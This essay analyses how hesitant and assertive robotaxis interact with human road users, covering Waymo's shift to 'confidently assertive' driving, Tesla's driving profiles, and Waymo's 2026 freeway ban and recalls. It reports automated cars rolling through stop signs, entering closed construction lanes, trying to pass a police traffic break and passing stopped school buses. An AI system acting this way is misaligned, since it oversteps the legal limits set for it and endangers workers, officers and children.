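In Reddy's traffic simulations, drivers on a side road waited longer when the AVs on the main road were recognisable and less defensive, because they held out for larger gaps. *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency* reports that simulations that left out such adaptation underestimated the delay by up to 75%. Yet when AVs made up a large share of the traffic, defensive ones delayed the side road even more, probably because cars evenly spaced 3.5 seconds apart leave few gaps of the roughly 6 seconds that drivers want.

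In LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Ophelia Deroy, the senior researcher on the 2021 games, warns of another kind of delay, in which AVs queue at the side of the road because nobody lets them join the traffic. For this to happen, drivers would have to close gaps in front of waiting AVs. The turning experiments and the Waymo recordings instead tested how readily people pull out in front of an AV that is already moving.

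## Hesitant and assertive robotaxis on public roads

Deroy warned about people who refuse to let automated vehicles (AVs) into traffic. On public roads, AVs have also failed to move after someone yielded to them.

Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied such moments in *The Halting Problem* (2023). They analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos by enthusiasts testing the cars, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023). The cars were Waymo's and Tesla's, according to Choi's *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions*.

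### Two offers that went wrong

In one video, a family of four stands at the side of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. A self-driving car approaches and slows down. The two adults wave it on, but it stops next to them for 11 seconds. As the family starts to cross, the car starts moving, and they jump back onto the sidewalk. Somebody in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

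The family had waved the car on, and a human driver would probably have gone or waved back. Because the car stood still for so long, they had good reason to think it was waiting for them. More regard for others would not have helped, since the car had already waited 11 seconds for people who wanted it to go. In the Iowa interviews, a wave made drivers more confident about going, but a wave can only help if the driver or the software recognises it.

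The family got out of the way, so Brown overstated what happened when telling the university that the car stops to avoid hitting pedestrians but "ends up driving into them anyway". But people who have just stepped in front of a stationary car have little room if it starts moving.

Choi describes another encounter, in which a self-driving car had right of way at an intersection but let five other cars go first. According to Brown, the other drivers slowed down to show that they would yield, but the software did not treat this as an offer. The wait wasn't courteous, because drivers who have already slowed down to yield gain little when the other car waits.

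These videos are better evidence of how encounters go wrong than of how often they do. They average about 15 minutes each, and people may prefer to upload eventful trips. The researchers studied sequences in depth rather than counting them, which was reasonable for their purpose but doesn't allow even a rough estimate of what share of cars hesitate like this.

### How movement makes an offer

In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, Brown (2024) names five elements of movement that people use to communicate in traffic: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Drivers combine them to make and accept offers, make requests, show urgency and display preferences. The list comes from video of road users in India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States.

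In a merge, the elements might work as follows.

| Element | What a human driver might do with it | How an AV could cause a misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | The through driver lets a gap grow, as an offer | It always keeps a long gap, which looks like a standing offer |
| Speed | The merging driver accelerates, accepting the offer | It slows down to check, which looks like a refusal |
| Position | The merging driver moves towards the line, showing urgency | It moves over to avoid a cone, which looks like a request |
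| Indicating | The merging driver asks for room | It signals long before it is ready to move |
| Stopping | The merging driver gives up on this gap | It halts because of a fault, which looks like yielding |

Stopping causes the most trouble. In a talk also called *The halting problem* (2021), Brown compared pauses on the road to pauses in conversation, which people use on purpose, for example to get somebody's attention. Drivers sometimes pause to yield. A self-driving car that halts suddenly usually breaks no rule and may be doing the safe thing, but other drivers expect a pause to mean something, so they can end up in a standoff with the car.

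In the group's recordings, self-driving cars most often responded to unusual situations by halting. Brown mentions halts for situations that were only mildly unusual, such as a slightly misplaced traffic cone and a four-way stop where another driver was slow to enter. These halts resemble the ambiguous yielding that made drivers hesitate in the New York experiment by Yang and colleagues.

*Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area* (2025) examined recordings of drivers yielding to pedestrians and found that people used hand gestures more often where priority was ambiguous than where it was regulated. Drivers gestured to settle who would go, and pedestrians to thank them. A car with nobody in the driver's seat has to communicate all of this through its motion.

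### An offer doesn't last

Brown's more recent work focuses on timing. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes AVs that stop at a four-way intersection and then take a very long time to decide whether to go. Sometimes they finally start at the same moment as another car and stop again.

A human driver who has offered the AV its turn may watch for a second or two, conclude that the AV isn't coming, and go. If the AV's software has just classified the way as clear, both cars start and then brake, and the order of arrival no longer settles who goes first, as it did a few seconds earlier. Drivers can decide to go in under a second, as many did in the Delft turning experiment, so if an AV needs several seconds to accept an offer, the other driver may often have withdrawn it.

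Hannah Pelikan, who works with Brown and films self-driving shuttle buses, argues in the Stockholm account that stopping to show uncertainty can create new problems, because human interaction has no "time-out mode". If people are making space for a vehicle, Pelikan says, it should accelerate quickly and use the space.

This is an argument for assertive driving on grounds of clarity. It only requires the AV to go when somebody has yielded to it, not to give its own delay more weight than other people's. But responding faster makes mistakes more serious. A car that accelerates whenever a pedestrian's arm moves would be much worse than one that waits 11 seconds.

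*Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* describes an earlier, narrower attempt to make an automated car less timid. The engineers programmed "piggybacking", in which a driver goes out of turn at an intersection to keep traffic flowing. They found this relatively easy because the car already tracked the order of arrival and could tell whether its path was clear. It is harder to recognise when a slowing car is offering to yield, since cars slow in the same way for other reasons. Developers may therefore find it easier to make an AV bolder than to make it better at recognising what people intend.

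### How Waymo changed its cars

Waymo's cars were becoming more assertive by mid-2025. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, saw a Waymo creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. Waymo told reporters that it wanted its cars to be assertive so that they would blend in and be more predictable.

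Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

Passengers and reporters noticed changes in several manoeuvres. The table combines accounts from a Wall Street Journal article, Human Progress' extract from it, Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* and EVMagz's *Waymo Robotaxis Shift to More Assertive Driving Style Confirmed by Alphabet Unit*.

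| Situation | Earlier behaviour | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Junctions | Hung back | Pushes into gaps |
| Four-way and other stop signs | Gave way to others | Sometimes rolls through without stopping |
| Traffic lights | Moved off gently | Accelerates more briskly |
| Parked cars and other obstacles | Could wait behind them for minutes | Hesitates less and passes closer |
| Crosswalks | Waited | Moves off as soon as the person has passed its front |

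Ludwick's statements are good evidence of what Waymo intended. The evidence for individual manoeuvres is weaker because it consists mostly of what people happened to notice. People who have heard that the cars are now aggressive may also see aggression in driving that has not changed.

Some of these changes are closer to aggressive driving than others. A pedestrian named Schreiber told The Wall Street Journal he was "taken off guard" when a Waymo accelerated just after he had walked past its front. He didn't have to jump aside, so this was assertive rather than aggressive. Creeping forward while somebody is still crossing is closer to aggressive, because it puts pressure on the person.

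Rolling through a stop sign breaks the law but takes nobody's turn if the intersection is empty. The same is true of the illegal U-turns that EVMagz mentions, if nobody has to brake for them. Pushing into a gap could be assertive or aggressive, depending on how hard the driver behind has to brake. None of these accounts includes that measurement. Mobileye's rule against reckless cut-ins would forbid only the aggressive kind.

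Some hesitation remained after the change. In May, a reader quoted in Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) complained that Waymos freeze or overreact to minor obstacles, causing confusion and traffic jams. By August the company was operating in 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that its cars kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for. A car can be assertive at a familiar junction and still freeze in front of something its software can't classify, and making it more assertive would do little to prevent that freezing.

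### What passengers want, and what Tesla lets them choose

Passengers also have reasons to prefer more assertive cars. In a story quoted by Human Progress, Jennifer Jeffries had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos since May 2024. She used to avoid them for trips downtown, after one left her stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She now takes Waymos downtown and thinks they manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver.

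Basu and colleagues (2017) found that people wanted an automated car to drive significantly more defensively than they drove themselves. People also tended to choose the style they believed was their own, so many of them thought they drove more cautiously than they actually did. Their preferences varied with the situation.

The two findings are compatible because defensive driving differs from hesitation. A passenger may want the car to leave more room on the highway and still want it to pull out around a furniture van. The study suggests that a manufacturer shouldn't simply copy each owner's driving, since owners may not like the result.

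Neither Jeffries nor Basu's participants were in the other car, though. An assertive car saves its passenger time, but the driver behind may lose time by braking. Evidence from outside the car is harder to find. Hauber, Preis and Engeln write in *Calibrating Autonomous Vehicles’ Prosociality in Interaction with Human Road Users* that there is little real-world evidence on when AVs should act prosocially, and toward whom. They collected some in San Francisco through 13 observations of traffic and 28 interviews.

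Tesla gives the person in the car some control over how assertively it drives. In 2021, test versions of its Full Self-Driving software, which a human driver must supervise, offered profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive. The Assertive profile followed other cars more closely, changed lanes more often to gain speed, and could roll through stop signs.

In February 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to disable the rolling stops, after objections from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The software had let cars pass through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour, but only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, so the manoeuvre was illegal but not inconsiderate. NHTSA did not ask Tesla to remove the profiles themselves, but in October 2025 it asked the company for information about a faster profile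 called Mad Max.

A selectable profile in effect lets the passenger decide how much other people's time counts. A passenger who picks the boldest setting when late for work makes nearby drivers more likely to have to brake, and those drivers have no say in the choice. A regulator can limit the range of settings, as NHTSA did with stop signs, but a rule about stopping is much easier to write than one about the smallest acceptable gap.

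### Closed lanes, police and school buses in 2026

At the end of 2026, Waymo's cars were not driving on US freeways. The incidents that led to this had little to do with merging or yielding to other drivers, though they could easily be mistaken for a result of assertive driving.

On May 18, Waymo vehicles drove into active construction zones (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). In June, Waymo recalled thousands of robotaxis after cars had driven past ramp closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). A recall of this kind normally means a software update, so the vehicles stay in service.

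The problem continued after the update. Citing the company's later filing, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. That week, three Waymos entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

A day after the construction incident, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, driving slowly ahead of traffic to hold it back. A Waymo tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before they blocked its way. The headline of Woodard (2026), *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*, suggests that the car got past, but the article describes only an attempt.

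The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11. It called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. A spokesperson told KQED that the traffic break had also contributed. The restriction covers both testing and passenger service, and will stay until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

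The order applied only to California, but Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets too. Safety problems had now led the company to halt freeway rides in California twice in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo told Newsweek that there were no injuries or collisions near the Highway 101 site (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

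On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no permanent fix for that problem by the end of the month, so it temporarily kept its cars off freeways.

The other recall concerned how the cars behave at intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision that Claims Journal describes in *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A Waymo had followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, before it filed the recall. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes both recalls as involving human instructions that the cars don't handle well.

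NHTSA was also looking into robotaxis that passed stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. The inquiry covers nearly 3,000 vehicles. Waymo released a software update to address the problem in late 2025, but Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after the update.

| Incident | What the car failed to do | Was another road user negotiating for the same space? |
|---|---|---|
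| Construction zones | Stay out of a closed lane | No |
| Traffic break | Stay behind the police | No, the police were holding everybody back |
| Officer at an intersection | Keep to an instruction once the officer was out of sight | No, the officer was deciding who went |
| School buses | Stop when the law requires it | No, the bus had absolute priority |

Of these incidents, the traffic break is the most plausibly linked to assertive driving. If software treats two slow police cars as ordinary slow traffic, it may overtake them, as a confident driver would. This explanation is a guess, and the DMV's order was about construction zones, not driving style. A more timid car might also have failed to recognise the police but stayed behind them, and nobody would have noticed the error.

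Making the cars more considerate, as measured by social value orientation (SVO), would not have reliably solved the problem. Neither an SVO angle nor a courtesy cost would penalise overtaking a police car, because the police car loses no time. The people at risk are further ahead, perhaps beyond the sensors' range. Handling closed lanes and police instructions requires a fixed limit on what the planner may choose, like those in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and software that recognises when the limit applies.

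### What the crash figures can't settle

None of the freeway incidents ended in a collision, so they don't show whether assertive driving causes crashes. Total crash figures don't show it either. WDEF reports 696 crashes involving Waymo since 2021, but not the miles driven or how many of the crashes were Waymo's fault. Rivers reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but this doesn't compare the cars with Waymo's earlier software. If the figure had been 97.5% before the cars became more assertive, their rate of serious crashes would have doubled while staying far below the human rate.

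Figures for each type of crash are more useful than the total, because assertiveness could reduce some types and increase others without changing the total. A car that hesitates less should surprise the driver behind less often, which would mean fewer rear-end crashes. But it also takes smaller gaps, so crashes while merging or turning might increase.

Waymo researchers Kusano and colleagues (2025) published rates for 11 types of crash over 56.7 million driverless miles. Injury-causing crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than for human drivers. But the data end in January 2025, before most of the reports of bolder driving, so they mainly cover the period when people called the cars too polite. They are a useful baseline, but they can't show how bolder driving affected crash rates.

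Even with later figures, a moderate change in crash rates would be hard to detect. If assertive driving made one type of crash 50% more common, researchers would need about 78 crashes of that type before the change and 117 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, assuming Waymo drove equally far in both periods. Waymo also entered new cities and changed its vehicles over the same period, and either could alter the crash rate.

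Counting near misses would give an answer sooner. Waymo's cars record the vehicles around them, so the company could count how often another driver has to brake hard after one of its cars merges, turns or enters an intersection. It could then compare the rate per thousand manoeuvres, instead of per mile, between software versions on the same streets. If other drivers have to brake hard no more often than before, the cars have become more assertive without becoming more aggressive.
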